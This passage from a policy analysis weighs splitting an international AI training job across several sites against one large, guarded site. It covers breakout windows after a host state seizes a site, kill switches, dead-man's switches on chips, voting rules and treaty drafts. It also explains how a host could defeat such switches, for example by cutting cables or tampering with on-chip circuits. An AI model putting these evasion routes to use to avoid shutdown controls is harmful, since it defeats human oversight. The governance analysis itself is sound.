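| 10 | A tenth | 10 | None | The job stops |

Splitting the model into more parts makes it harder to assemble, but it also makes the loss of a site more damaging. Two parts look like a good compromise if the hosts belong to two rival blocs. Five sites in one bloc would hold the first half of the layers, and five in the other would hold the second half. No host could complete the model with only its allies' help, and no single government could stop the job. Either bloc could still stop it by withdrawing all five of its sites.

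This arrangement would also ease the communication problem. Each site would exchange gradients for only half of the model, and with low-communication training, five copies could drift apart instead of ten. But a host that seized its site would have half of a trained model, a larger head start than a tenth. Nobody has measured how much computation it would take to train the other half around it, so the regime would have to set a lower site limit than the simple formula gives.

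Alternatively, one neutral site could hold a few of the model's layers, and each of the other sites could hold all the remaining layers. Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar arrangement for running finished models. If the neutral site held five of 100 layers, it would need about 8,000 H100-equivalents, and the job could lose any other site and keep 90 per cent of its speed. But Scher and Thiergart caution that the withheld part has to be hard to replace. A host with 95 layers might be able to train a substitute for the missing five with fairly little compute. Withholding more layers would make this harder but would require a larger neutral site. To hold half of the layers, it would need about 81,000 H100-equivalents, five times the site limit.

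## Would one large, better guarded site be preferable?

One large site would be the better choice if other states could reliably stop it soon after a seizure and keep the host from copying the model. In the ten-site example, they would have 20 days to stop it, or about two hours if the trends described earlier continued for two years. Most proposals rely on switches built into the chips or on military force. Nobody has yet made such switches strong enough to resist a government, and few states would use force against a nuclear power.

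### Where four proposals put the computing

Scher and colleagues avoid the conflict by allowing almost no large jobs. Their draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so large sites would mostly run existing models. They favour consolidating chips partly for deterrence, because a state that expects others to disable its site has less reason to break the agreement.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose putting all of the world's advanced AI development in one facility and banning large training runs everywhere else. The facility would be in a neutral place, have no internet connection, and be guarded by patrols and biometric locks. These defences would help against spies and thieves, but not much against a government that controls the surrounding territory. Hausenloy and colleagues would also accept a network of fewer than ten coordinated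 labs, though they warn of tradeoffs in security and control.

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes something in between. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founding members would be the United States, four close intelligence partners and four countries essential to making chips. Half the computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches, in case the United States took over the data centres once AGI existed. MacAskill calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

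The plan sets no site limit and aims for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. A run three to ten times the size of GPT-6 Astra's would use 3 × 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. If the project did such a run in 100 days, the American half of its chips could reach the example's decisive compute of 10²⁶ FLOP in two to seven days, so the kill switches would have to work within that time.

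Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, an Oxford-led memo, worry about a different danger, dependence on foreign models. They address countries with plenty of AI talent but too little computing to keep up with the United States and China. They recommend a few core facilities, fewer than one per member state. They think members could network their data centres for pretraining, but expect concentrated computing to keep "marginal performance advantages".

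The memo relies on five planned European sites with more than 100,000 AI chips each. If each chip were only as fast as an H100, a host that seized one of these sites would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. Two such sites could run the approved job in the example.

| Proposal | Where large jobs would run | Main danger it addresses | Check on the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Almost nowhere | Superintelligent AI | Inspectors, remote deactivation and, as a last resort, force |
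| Hausenloy and colleagues | One facility | Unsafe AI development and theft | A neutral location |
| Forethought | Founding countries, half in the United States | Control by one country | Kill switches and divided weights |
| Abecassis and colleagues | A few core facilities | Dependence on the United States and China | Shared governance |

All four rely on checks that would shorten the breakout window or make a seizure less likely, and none caps the size of a site.

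### What a single site would save

The approved job in the example needs about 146,000 H100-equivalents at one site, compared with 162,000 across ten. At Colossus 2's price per H100-equivalent, using one site would save about $0.5 billion. The project would also avoid the cost of an international fibre ring, up to $1.1 billion if the whole ring ran over land. It could train with smaller batches, which by the earlier estimate would reduce the data needed by about a tenth. It could also adopt new training methods that need fast links between all the chips.

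Talent is a weaker reason to put the chips together, because a project could put its researchers in one city and its chips somewhere else. Abecassis and colleagues argue that core facilities are necessary to bring together enough good researchers. Hausenloy and colleagues, who want a single facility, think researchers could work remotely.

Guarding one perimeter is easier than guarding ten. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles is a precedent for putting foreign inspectors at the gate. Scher and colleagues note that its inspectors could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any vehicle leaving certain former missile factories if it was big enough to carry a relevant missile. But inspectors at an AI site would have to look for something as small as a hard drive, since one is enough to hold the example's finished model.

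A single site also puts the model within reach of one government instead of ten. If each host government had a 2 per cent chance of taking the model during the job, the overall risk would be 2 per cent with one host and 18 per cent with ten hosts that each held a full copy. This difference matters most for jobs larger than decisive compute, where keeping sites small doesn't protect the model. For those jobs, one site is safer than ten full copies unless its host is much less trustworthy than the average of the ten. Dividing the model's layers among the ten sites would remove the single site's advantage.

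### How fast would other states have to act?

By the earlier formula, one site can do the whole job if the breakout window is at most the decisive compute times the time allowed, divided by the job's size. In the example, this limit is 20 days. The next table shows how the limit changes for larger jobs. Every job takes 100 days, and the last two rows follow the earlier two-year trend.

| Case | Approved job (FLOP) | Size of the site (H100-equivalents) | Longest acceptable window |
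|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 5 × 10²⁶ | 146,000 | 20 days |
| A job the size of GPT-6 Astra | 10²⁷ | 292,000 | 10 days |
| The example after one year | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 730,000 | 32 hours |
| The example after two years | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | 3.6 million | 2 hours |

Twenty days leaves time for diplomacy if it moves quickly. The MIRI draft gives a state accused of a violation 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the treaty's Executive Council then calls an inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours. These steps take six days, plus however long the Council takes to decide. But after one year of the trend, a host could reach decisive compute before its reply to the first complaint was due. The draft does, however, let states skip such steps in an emergency.

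The project could lengthen the acceptable window by running the job more slowly. If the job in the example took 270 days instead of 100, the site would need only 54,000 H100-equivalents and the window would be 54 days. Approving only jobs that reach a fixed level of capability would keep the window at 20 days.

These windows don't cover a host country that waits for a checkpoint. If it had all of the project's hardware in its territory, it could finish the last five days of training in five days, whereas it would need 45 days with only one of ten sites.

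### Would a kill switch work against the host?

Most kill switches now under development are meant for AI systems that act outside human control, not for seized data centres. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes AI companies building such switches. The people running a data centre want to shut down a system that is out of control, whereas people who have seized the data centre want to keep the system running.

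Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international AI agreements and find kill switches in four of them. They consider a complete shutdown reliable because the operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) similarly describes shutdown as relatively straightforward if the AI is confined to data centres. Both judgements are reasonable as long as a cooperative operator controls the site. Koopmanschap and Barten leave disputes over sovereignty, such as a seizure of the site, out of their analysis.

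A host can defeat a switch that waits for an "off" signal by cutting the cable or shielding the building, and MAGIC's facility would have no internet connection anyway. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes a dead-man's switch, which stops the chip unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. The switch relies on the small circuits described earlier, which ration a chip's calculations. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about half a per cent of an H100.

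Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't halt legitimate work. If necessary, couriers could carry new licences to the site on storage devices. This arrangement would suit an isolated facility with a 20-day window. With a two-hour window, the licences would have to expire within two hours, and even a short communications failure could stop the approved job.

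In Petrie's design, each circuit's allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. Other states could therefore lock a seized site by briefly cutting its power, without destroying anything. Backup batteries and generators would prevent this, so the regime would have to limit them. But then every ordinary power cut would also stop the approved job until new licences arrived.

The design makes tampering laborious. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits on a chip without breaking the logic beside them, and the features of advanced chips are too small for most circuit-editing tools. But Petrie designed it mainly to stop a well-funded non-state group working in secret, and he treats a government that openly attacks chips in its possession as a harder case. The host of a single large site would have 146,000 H100-equivalents to experiment on, and unlocking a ninth of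 them would give it as much computing as a site at the original limit.

A harsher option is to make chips destroy themselves when they detect tampering. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests blowing internal fuses, deleting calibration data or fracturing the silicon. This could close the window almost at once. But a false alarm or a saboteur could then ruin up to $4.8 billion of equipment, so a project would probably want the fuses to respond only to a physical attack on their own chip.

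Location checks, another common proposal, would not help if a host seized a site, because the chips would stay where they are. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes chips that determine which country they are in by measuring signal delays, which could expose smuggling.

Chipmaking may offer a precedent for remotely disabling a seized site. According to *Building the Pause Button*, a web page by the campaign group PauseAI, the Dutch company ASML can remotely disable the machines that print advanced chips, mostly in case of an invasion of Taiwan. Those machines also need constant expert maintenance, so an invader might struggle to use them even if they weren't disabled. The need for maintenance may protect a seized AI site less, because the site would have to run for only a few weeks.

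Like multi-state licences, such switches are still some years off. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts remote enforcement and control by several parties in the third phase of its plan, after further research.

### Who may press it?

The rules for using a switch matter as much as the hardware. In the MIRI draft, remote deactivation would let the Executive Council disable chips whose use it can't verify. But the Council acts only by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an order to disable a site on its own soil. With a dead-man's switch, the chips would stop unless their permission to run was renewed. If renewal needed consensus, the host couldn't keep them running on its own, but either government could stop the approved job by refusing to renew.

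Under MacAskill's plan, if each of the nine founders could use the switch alone, any of them could interrupt the job for its own reasons. Requiring six of the nine to agree would reduce that risk, as joint approval does with shared licences, and still let the others act without the host's agreement. The plan would already divide the model among the founders and use a two-thirds rule for decrypting it.

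Voting rules restrained a dominant partner in Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network and that MacAskill uses as a model. Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, reports that the United States began with about 60 per cent of the votes but needed some allied support for important decisions. A new agreement in 1973 capped its share at 40 per cent. This suggests a powerful country may accept such limits when it wants partners, but it offers little evidence about whether the country would still obey them after seizing a site that could give it a decisive advantage.

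### Staff, location and force

A multinational staff would make a secret takeover difficult. The MIRI draft requires American and Chinese inspectors to be on site and to approve each monitored run in writing. Staff from several countries could raise the alarm and might have time to stop the chips themselves. Governments can pass on such an alarm quickly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes an American system that, in its first year, cut the time urgent intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

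The host's soldiers could still detain the foreign staff within minutes. Holding them inside the building might even protect the host, because their governments would be reluctant to bomb the building. Foreign staff are useful mainly for giving warning, so a regime would still need some way to disable the site from outside.

Location largely determines whether that is possible. If the host were a small country without nuclear weapons, other states could credibly threaten to cut off or strike the site. But a stronger neighbour could also invade, so the regime would have to consider who else might seize it. The choice of host would also narrow over time as electricity needs grew. At Colossus 2's efficiency, the example's single site would draw about 126 megawatts, which many countries could supply, but the site needed two years later would draw more than 3,000.

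A treaty could give the site a special legal status, but *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, points out that a government with a legal claim to a data centre doesn't necessarily control it. Control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements. It is also open to bargaining. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* finds that existing partnerships in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia vary significantly in how they balance American operational control against the host's sovereignty.

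Military bases offer strong protection, but Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres near sensitive bases because inspections could expose secrets. They also recommend keeping other computing out of AI data centres, so that enforcement against the AI chips doesn't disrupt unrelated services. Keeping other computing out of a single pooled site would make other states less hesitant to shut it down.

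Political bargaining may put the site in the least suitable country. MacAskill places half of the computing in the United States, partly because the country would be unlikely to join otherwise and because electricity there is generally cheap. But a threat to bomb a seized site would be least believable in the United States. The other founders could instead withhold chips and chipmaking equipment, which would hurt over several years but would not stop a site that already had its chips.

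The MIRI draft allows force as a last resort. Any member with credible evidence of a serious violation may sabotage or destroy AI hardware without waiting for a Council vote, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. The other parties promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but a host that had just broken the treaty might not keep that promise.

### One target and one point of failure

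Strong defences could make a site harder to shut down if its host seized it. Air defences, buried power lines and large fuel stores protect a project from outside attack, but they would also protect the host after a seizure. The partners would therefore have to leave some weakness they could exploit, such as reliance on a power line from a neighbouring country, and enemies could exploit it too.

A single site would also be an obvious target for countries outside the project. MacAskill lists cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and even war among the threats other countries might make if the United States tried to build AGI alone. A multinational project might provoke less hostility, but excluded countries could still feel threatened. One successful strike on a single site would stop the whole job, whereas losing one of ten sites would delay it by at most 11 days. The project could protect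 its progress by keeping encrypted checkpoints elsewhere, but it would still need another site with enough chips to resume the job.

With one large site, the partners would also lose the balance between countries that the 1946 planners relied on. If the host country seized the site, the other partners would have nothing comparable unless they had kept large sites of their own in reserve.

Quick disabling would not help either if the host secretly copied the model and left the training run alone. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that developers may be unable to prevent theft by determined states without a government's help. At a single site, the host government is best placed both to provide that help and to steal the model. The partners could station their own security teams there, but this would offer little protection unless the host's engineers and police were kept away from the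 weights.

### A temporary exemption for one job

A regime could keep its normal site limit and allow one site to exceed it for a single approved job. The MIRI draft has a similar exemption for training runs, under which its technical body may authorise runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology or safety tests, and either Council member may veto the decision. An exemption for a site would also need rules on how the extra chips arrive and what happens to them after the job.

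In the example, the site would grow from 16,000 H100-equivalents to 146,000. If the operator used the same Grace Blackwell chips as OpenAI's latest run, the increase would fill about 700 racks. Moving them in and out for each job would be slow and would leave expensive hardware idle. The operator could instead leave them in place and lock them between jobs, but then the host would permanently have the larger site on its territory, and only the lock would prevent unapproved use of the added racks.

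The benefit is that other states would have to be ready to respond for only part of the year. With one 100-day job a year, the site would be above its normal limit for 27 per cent of the year. During those days, the regime could use shorter licences and send more inspectors, and other states could keep forces on alert. They might be able to sustain this level of readiness for 100 days but not all year.

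A limited period also reduces the chance that a coup or an unexpected crisis happens while the large site is running. It offers much less protection against a host that plans ahead, because the host knows the schedule and can wait until the last week, when the model is nearly finished.

The exemption should lapse unless the members renew it. Under the MIRI draft, urgent changes to its thresholds similarly lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them. A 100-day job with 30-day permits would need three renewals. Each renewal would let the partners stop the job if they saw signs of a seizure, but it would also let any government with a veto demand concessions.

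When the job ends, inspectors can count the racks that leave and check that the remaining chips are within the limit, but they can't rule out that someone kept a copy of the model. The project would have to prevent copying throughout the run, because removing the extra chips afterward would not undo any copying.
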